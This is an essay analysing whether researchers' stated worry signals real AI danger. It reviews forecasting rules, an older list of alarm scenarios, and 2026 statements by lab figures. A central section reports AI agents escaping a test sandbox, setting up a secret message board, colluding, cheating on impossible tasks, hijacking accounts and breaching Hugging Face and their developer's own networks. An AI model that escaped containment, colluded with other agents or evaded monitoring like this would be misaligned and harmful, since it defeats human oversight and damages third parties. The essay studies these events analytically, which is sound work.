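Copying other people's opinions can be reasonable. A speech recognition researcher who has never studied AI safety may do better to trust a colleague than her own first impressions, but her agreement adds no evidence. The opinion people copy may also be a reaction to something vivid rather than informative. Another commenter in Ought's competition said that a demonstration can make people feel a risk without showing a real one, and gave the example of a compelling virtual-reality experience.

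Researchers' stated worry becomes a worse guide to danger if policy depends on it. If a law halted the training of new models as soon as half of the researchers at the leading companies called the danger serious, the companies would have a reason to hire people who worry less, and campaigners would have a reason to persuade undecided researchers to call the danger serious. A researcher who privately put the danger at 5% but wanted a halt would say it was serious, while one who put it at 30% but thought a halt would only help China would say it wasn't. Their answers would then reflect what they wanted the government to do, and the rates at which researchers raised the alarm before the law would be no guide to the rates afterwards.

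Shah avoided a small version of this problem by telling entrants in the competition to ignore the chance that his yearly interviews would annoy researchers into opposing safety. That is fine in a thought experiment, but a real government couldn't ignore that risk. Secret ballots would help by removing pressure from employers and colleagues, but they wouldn't stop people from voting for the policy they prefer.

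### Why their agreement matters even if they are wrong

Shah cared what researchers think because companies and governments listen to them. He said he was assuming the risk was real for the sake of the question, and he wanted to know whether anybody would act on it.

The physicists of 1939 illustrate his point. As far as Joliot's group in France could tell, the telegram asking them to delay publication came from two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Szilard had been thinking about the problem for longer than anyone, but he didn't have Fermi's standing to persuade people.

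Even prestigious researchers can act on bad information. After the French published, George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, had to decide whether his group should publish too. According to Szilard, Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they were no longer secret. But Szilard had told the physicist about them and sworn him to secrecy. Pegram let the papers appear, partly because of Rabi's mistake.

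The worry that researchers voice is a reasonable way to predict whether companies and governments will take precautions, but a poor way to find out whether precautions are needed. A forecast of whether a government will act should draw on the small group of people its ministers consult. To find out whether AI is dangerous, it is better to ask people with good information, good forecasting records and little to gain from the answer, even if they have no influence on ministers.

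### Three things to watch instead

People who distrust researchers' worry could watch for harm, for costly actions or for dangerous abilities.

| Yardstick | What it detects | Who decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses | Harm that has already happened | Investigators, courts or whoever settles the forecasting question | It comes late, and people dispute whether AI was the cause |
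| Costly actions, such as pauses or resignations | How much people will give up because of their worry | The person or company that acts | Motives are mixed, and few people can afford to act |
| Capability thresholds in a developer's safety policy | A particular dangerous ability | Usually the developer | The developer sets the threshold, and nobody may test for the ability that matters |

Damage is the hardest warning sign to fake. One draft forecasting question asked whether, by 2032, an event caused by AI would result in at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage, in 2021 dollars. Someone raised MCAS, the automatic control system that many people blame for more than 100 deaths on Boeing aircraft. MCAS didn't seem to be AI, but it was unclear how much AI a similar system would need for a crash to count. It was also unclear whether to count an accident in which the AI worked as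 expected but people used it badly.

People can also get used to damage. One of Aaronson's commenters recalled that people once expected the first death caused by a self-driving car to end the whole project, and complained that nobody cared any more. The complaint is exaggerated, but a threshold of 100 deaths might well pass with little reaction if the deaths came one at a time. The worst problem is that a damage threshold gives no warning of a disaster if no smaller ones come before it.

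Actions that involve sacrifice are better evidence than words, because fewer people will give up a salary or a product launch over a danger they don't believe in. Suppose researchers resign in protest in 30% of the cases where danger is near and in only 3% of the rest. A wave of resignations would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 53%, compared with 28% for the original alarm. But if nobody resigned, the chance would still be 7%, because most dangerous cases would pass without resignations. The pauses and resignations of 2026 are evidence of this kind, and they deserve more weight than what the same people say in interviews.

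Actions that seem to show worry can still be misread. In the 1930s Szilard patented his idea for a nuclear chain reaction to control what others did with it, then gave the patent to the British government for free to keep it secret. Some British physicists suspected him of trying to make money. Today a company might pause because its leaders fear the model is dangerous, because its lawyers fear legal trouble, or because the model isn't ready. Resigning is a much smaller sacrifice for a wealthy researcher than for a junior one whose visa depends on the job.

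Capability thresholds are the only one of the three that can give a warning before anyone is hurt or has to resign. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. The announcement concerned what the model could do to computer systems, which people can test without defining general intelligence or counting how many researchers are worried.

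The tests have to be specific to be useful. Aaronson complained that the pause letter's limit, "more powerful than" GPT-4, had no clear meaning. It presumably covered models with more parameters, but perhaps not models that only had more reinforcement learning. He preferred tests of particular behaviour, such as an outside group's check of whether GPT-4 could deceive people hired online. However, a model can pass every such test and still be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to check.

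The other weakness is that OpenAI set the threshold and decided when its own model had crossed it. Declaring a model dangerous can reduce a company's sales or serve as advertising, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has an incentive to understate the danger or overstate it. Aaronson argued that all of society should have a say in which dangerous behaviours the tests look for. It would help at least as much if someone other than the developer decided whether a model had passed.

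## Proposed alarm events and what followed those that happened

McCluskey's 2021 post mostly lists events that might frighten AI researchers. He gave each one odds, which he said he had made up and did not plan to defend. He wrote the list eleven months before ChatGPT came out, so he can't have chosen the events to fit what happened later. The table's last column compares his scenarios with events up to late November 2026.

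| Scenario | McCluskey's odds | Happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The field's new leaders agree that AI is risky and will pass human level in the 2030s | 15% | Partly |
| Investors put billions into brand-new AI companies | 20% valid alarm, 15% false alarm | Yes, but the money itself raised no clear alarm |
| A company spends about $100 billion on computing in one year | 20% valid alarm, 10% false alarm | Plans of that size by 2024, with no clear alarm |
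| Military leaders start a race to human-level AI | 8% | Not in this form |
| A leading country starts a huge, peaceful AI project | 5% | No |
| AIs overtake people in one field after another, causing confusion | 15% | Largely |
| Software that rewrites itself causes Stuxnet-like attacks | 10% alarm, 60% blow-ups without an alarm about AI | Partly |
| AI assistants and employees misbehave conspicuously | 30% alarm, 30% publicity without a clear alarm | Yes, but which of the two is unsettled |
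| A video-game character harms the company that owns the game | 8% | No |
| Mind uploading arrives before human-level AI | 8% | No |
| An AI becomes president of the United States | 0.1% | No |
| An AI secretly advises a politician | 5% | Hard to tell |
| A chatbot passes a rigorous Turing test but is too weak to be dangerous, so people conclude that AI is safe | 5% | Partly, in the early chatbot years |
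| An alarm comes some other way | 15% | Unsettled |
| Neither an alarm nor an interesting story about what prevented one | 25% | No |

The odds add up to 304%, which is possible because several of these events can happen in the same future. For example, a computer worm could spread during a boom in AI investment. Adding the odds for every row except the last gives the average number of events McCluskey expected, which is 2.8, or 3.7 if at least one happened.

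The last row is harder to reconcile with the others. He gave a 70% chance to blow-ups from self-rewriting software, with or without an alarm, and a 60% chance to publicity about misbehaving assistants. If these were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, which is less than the 25% he gave to nothing interesting happening. Either he thought these events would tend to occur together, or he didn't check whether the odds were consistent, which is plausible because he refused to defend them.

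He also thought that something might go badly wrong and people would blame each other instead of AI. He guessed that if a worm did a lot of damage, people would blame whoever wrote it more than the software. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages, people could plausibly blame all the harm on the users who had provoked it. If an AI adviser put its clients' savings into a Ponzi scheme, it would be hard to tell whether the adviser was incompetent or had the wrong goals. Events like these can do serious damage and still leave most researchers no more worried about AI.

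McCluskey set no deadline except the arrival of AI that exceeds human levels, so "no" in the table only means "not yet".

### Where the list stood in 2024

In late 2024, a reader went through the list and thought the world was very close to some of the alarms. Safe Superintelligence, a company with almost no product, had raised $1 billion, and Microsoft had in effect acquired Inflection, a $4 billion start-up. OpenAI and Microsoft were planning to spend $100 billion on a data centre, and DeepMind planned to spend as much on AI over several years.

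By September 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Investment is an ambiguous sign of danger, because people invest in whatever they think will be profitable. McCluskey expected false alarms from investment for much the same reason. The researchers who explained their fears in 2026 talked about what AI systems could do or the pressure to compete, and hardly mentioned budgets.

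Hinton and Bengio partly meet the condition about expert opinion, but McCluskey was imagining new leaders who would be at least as concerned as the old ones and would increasingly agree on a date. Some of the people now running AI laboratories are that concerned. Growing agreement on a date is doubtful, since the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected AGI, under a demanding definition, in 2050.

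The reader thought the confusion scenario sounded like a description of 2024, and it fits the dispute over GPT-6 Astra even better. The reader also thought GPT-4 had more or less brought about the Turing-test scenario. Any comfort in that was gone by 2026, when AI systems were breaking into real computers.

None of the scenarios about misbehaving AI had happened by 2024. The reader saw only "warning shots of warning shots" and thought the response to them was pretty random. The possible exception was the spring of 2023, when the pause letter, the statement on extinction and Hinton's resignation drew much more attention to safety.

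### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that can plan and use tools to carry out a multi-step task. OpenAI had put these agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped and set up a secret message board before eventually breaking into Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

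Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days examining limited records at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that should not have been in contact with each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 had joined the attack. Some had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat, such as finding the answers on another company's server. They wrote of a "collective" and pressed one another to accept "permadeath" for its sake, even if that meant failing at their own tasks.

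OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own networks more than once. The external investigators did not evaluate these attacks because they happened outside the period covered by the records the company shared.

Other cases soon came out. According to CBS News, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached external networks during internal tests, apparently on a smaller scale. Researchers then found about 18,000 messages that OpenAI's agents had left on an obscure German wiki, starting in May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that the agents had also hijacked two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the files thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no sign that this attempt had succeeded. OpenAI acknowledged some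 of the incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

This is close to McCluskey's scenario of misbehaving AI employees, which he took from a prediction by the researcher Paul Christiano. Unlike in the Tay case, there was no malicious user to blame, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

People could still blame OpenAI. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who found the activity from May, said that catching it then could have prevented the July breach. OpenAI has said that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. A researcher who sees the breach as a monitoring failure can conclude that OpenAI needs better security without becoming more worried about advanced AI.

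Good monitoring might well have stopped the breach, but it wouldn't explain why hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack that nobody wanted. The disclosures from Anthropic and Meta also make it harder to blame the problem on one company's carelessness. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, called the breach "clear evidence" that the world doesn't know how to build such systems safely. But he already took the risks of AI seriously, so his reaction is weak evidence of how the rest of the field responded.

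### A resignation and two replies

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him as writing that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears them express fear in private.

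If Coxon is right, people at the leading companies voiced much less worry than they felt in private. He was relaying what colleagues had told him, so his account can't show how common the fear was, but two of them quickly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising more capable systems, also supported Coxon, in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

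One person spoke and others found it easier to follow, much as in Granovetter's crowd. But Hubinger presented the fear as something he and his colleagues already felt, so his post is evidence that people voiced more worry rather than that they changed their beliefs.

Even stated worry rose less than the reaction suggests. Axios points out that influential people in AI had been giving similar odds for years. Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The audience changed in September, when Coxon's post got over 110 million views within days. Most of its readers can't have been AI researchers. People in AI laboratories can use "10%" as shorthand for not knowing what will happen, while a member of the public may hear it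 as they would a 10% chance of a plane crash.

Some people thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, and others thought it was marketing, since a company about to sell shares might gain by making its product sound powerful. The marketing theory doesn't fit Coxon. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Saying that the company has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build also seems unlikely to attract investors.

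Coxon's warning went further than his evidence. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. He also said that models that can tell when someone is testing them, once science fiction, had become a routine part of the job. He called events like the Hugging Face attack "warning shots" that made it easier to imagine American companies agreeing to slow down. Neither he nor Hubinger thought that current models could cause extinction.

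### Christiano and Amodei change their minds

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit the day after Coxon resigned. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now believed there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

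The first of his two reasons is that AI may soon do all the work of AI research. OpenAI had predicted this might be possible within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Once it happens, each improvement in AI would also make it better at producing the next one. He thought that within six months this could produce more progress in algorithms than the field has made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

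The other reason is that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can. Researchers had long thought that this might teach an agent to seek power and hide evidence of what it has done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical.

His odds imply that the risk grows with time. He puts it at 4% for the first year. If that year passes safely, the remaining 11 percentage points amount to a risk of about 11.5% over the next two years, or nearly 6% a year. He did not say what odds he would have given in June, so we know the direction of his change but not its size. McCluskey was quoting his predictions of misbehaving AI in 2021, so the agents' behaviour probably surprised him less than it surprised most people, and the speed of recent progress may have influenced him more.

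Amodei followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He cited the Hugging Face breach and faster progress since roughly the summer, which he thought came mainly from AI helping to build AI. In a January essay, he had written that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023, but he had also complained of "doomerism" that reminded him of religion or science fiction, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

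He admitted that the breach is easy to dismiss, because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worried about a later swarm with the same goals and greater ability, which he thought might be able, within 6 to 12 months, to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This prediction is more useful than most warnings because people can check it. If capable swarms get loose but still can't do anything like that by September 2027, he was too worried, at least about the timing.

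Amodei changed his position partly because he thinks a pause would now be useful. In 2023, he thought one made little sense because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Someone could accept that argument and want to slow down without having become more afraid.

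He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. "Pacing the frontier" was also the name of an open letter, and a signature on it would be as hard to interpret as signatures on earlier letters.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said this had been a primary topic of discussion at the company in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to bring in outside evaluators. Musk endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow. He thought companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls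 For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit misuse by customers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal OpenAI test and had not been released to anyone.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to escapes in laboratory tests as a collective shrug. The heads of two leading companies took this one seriously. It had reached another company's servers and was public.

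### Pauses, a paper and the autumn's warnings

OpenAI also announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It announced a wider pause in late September, after an agent in a training run had got round the limits on its internet access. The pauses were costly, but a few executives can order one, so they don't show how many of the company's researchers had become more worried.

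In late September, Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Hinton and Bengio had been openly worried since 2023, so their participation is little evidence that 2026 changed anyone's mind. Pachocki's participation is more interesting because he runs research at the company whose agents escaped. He had already written about the dangers of rapid self-improvement, in September or earlier, in a post that both Christiano and Amodei cited.

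Hinton sounded even more worried in November. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that he said he had heard at Christiano's talks in Toronto that an AI takeover could happen in the next 18 months, which he called terrifying. He planned to tell a group of government leaders about this that Friday. In December 2024 he had put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10–20%.

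Hinton said he was reacting to Christiano's opinion, so their alarm shouldn't count as two independent warnings. The 18-month figure may have come from OpenAI, since Christiano had cited its prediction that it might be able to automate AI research within that time. If so, the government leaders were hearing a company's forecast about its own products, relayed by two people who found it frightening.

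La Nouvelle Tribune also reports that Christiano told his audience that, without intervention and with laboratories building as fast as they can, a takeover would be something like a coin toss. This isn't directly comparable with his earlier 15%, which was an overall estimate, because the coin toss assumed that nobody stepped in. Both can be true over the same three years if he thinks an unchecked race is at most 30% likely, because 0.3 × 50% is 15%. But at 30% there is no room for a takeover in the other cases, and he said that the risk was exceptionally high even with realistic policies. So he had probably become more worried since September, unless he was speaking loosely.

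On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity might lose control of AI that improves itself without constraint. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* interprets his post as a reaction to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said that he and the company's Claude model had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof. If Alpöge's announcement did prompt the post, it would be a fire alarm in the purer sense, a display of ability that harmed no one. But Wang did not give it as his reason, and he wrote mainly about what future models might do. He also strongly believed that a good outcome was possible if the industry changed course.

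In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because he wanted the benefits, did not want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first, and believed AI could be built safely.

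The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on 19 November that "more and more people" were realising how quickly things were escalating. He gave no count, and people who meet the writer of a weekly AI newsletter will tend to follow AI more closely than most. *AI #195* (2026) also records another rise in computer incidents that week, most of them accompanied by assurances that no cyberattack was involved. For example, AI had overloaded a system, or a rush to install security fixes had crashed one. McCluskey's 60% was for something similar, trouble that AI helps to cause but that people classify as something else.

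### People who read the danger differently

Some specialists think talk of extinction draws attention away from dangers that people can test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical hazards need rigorous evaluation. For example, she warns that using current AI models to help operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*.

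She has a point about the evidence. Christiano wrote that his percentages express subjective beliefs and do not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. The breach is evidence that agents can cooperate to pursue goals nobody gave them. It is much weaker evidence that a future system could take over the world, which depends on how fast abilities grow and what people do in the meantime. But nobody can measure the frequency of an event that would happen only once, so waiting for such evidence means accepting whatever risk there is. Rabi made the same complaint about Fermi's "remote possibility".

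The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expects AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years, because defences take time to adapt. On his view, the summer's break-ins belong to a familiar struggle in which defenders eventually catch up. Amodei thinks defenders may not have time to catch up, because each generation of AI helps to build the next one faster. Damage from AI attacks should level off as companies improve their security if Kapoor is right, even while the models get better, but should keep growing if Amodei is right.

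Khlaaf and Kapoor are both worried about AI, and to a listener they could easily sound more worried than Brian Christian did in 2021. Under McCluskey's rule, they would then count towards an alarm about general intelligence, though neither was warning about it. A rule based on concern about extinction would exclude them, even though they are clearly worried.

Professional forecasters were calmer than AI experts, at least before the breach. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, gives the median answers:

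| Catastrophe by | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

Hubinger gave a more than 10% chance that everyone would die within ten years, while the median expert gave a 2% chance of the less severe outcome over about 24 years. So the people whose warnings spread in September were probably far more worried than a typical expert before anything happened.

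### Was it a fire alarm?

Several prominent people became more worried between July and November, or at least began to sound more worried. Some of them describe a change in their own views more clearly than others.

| Person | Before the breach | Afterwards | More worried, by their own account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" | Wants the whole industry to slow down | Yes, though partly a change of policy |
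| Paul Christiano | No figure in his statement | 15% chance of losing control within three years | Yes, by an unknown amount |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% chance of extinction within thirty years | Calls an 18-month warning terrifying | Apparently, but with no new figure |
| Jacob Coxon | Building models at two companies | Resigned | Enough to leave, with no figures |
| Evan Hubinger | Already thought AI could kill everyone | Over 10% chance of extinction within a decade | No, he voiced an existing belief |
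| Alexandr Wang | Not stated | Says the industry must change course | Not stated |

All six now sound more worried than Christian did in 2021, so each of them passes McCluskey's level rule. Most would probably have passed it in June too. A rule based on change in worry would count Amodei and Christiano, and probably Hinton and Coxon. It would leave out Hubinger unless it measured only voiced worry. Six people are also only 0.3% of the 2,000 leading researchers Shah had in mind, and they drew attention because they spoke, while researchers who read about the breach and were not worried did not make the news.

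The breach can be judged by the strict version of the 90% rule, which requires the event itself to push nine in ten researchers past the reference level. Well before the breach, about half of AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. If that answer counts as more worried than Christian, the breach could have pushed only about half of researchers past the reference level, too few to meet the rule however frightening it was.

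The looser reading requires only that nine in ten are above the level afterwards, and no published result comes near that. Sandle reports that more than half of researchers in the October poll favoured slowing or stopping. That is well short of 90%, and the poll measured a policy preference among people who had not answered before.

The only rule the breach might have met is the combined one, which requires at least half of researchers to become clearly more worried and at least half to end up above a fixed level of worry within six months. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July 2026, so the six months end on 21 January 2027. Checking whether the rule was met would require answers from the same researchers before and after the breach. The Forecasting Research Institute has the earlier answers, because it surveyed its panel in the spring, before the breach.

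That survey gives a rough idea of what a second round might show. When the institute asked forecasters to assume rapid progress in AI, their odds of a catastrophe roughly doubled. If the summer persuaded the typical expert that progress will be rapid, and the doubling applies to the longest period, her estimate for 2100 would rise from 5% to about 10%. Most of the panel could then truthfully say they were more worried, so a simple change rule would be met. Whether a level rule set at 10% was met would depend on how a few people rounded their estimates, and one set at 25% would be far from met.

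The panel's answers would still leave the cause uncertain. Between spring and winter, its members also saw Astra's scores, Coxon's resignation, two essays by Amodei and an unverified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Asking each member what changed their mind would help, though people don't always know. Amodei himself gave two reasons, the second of which was the breach.
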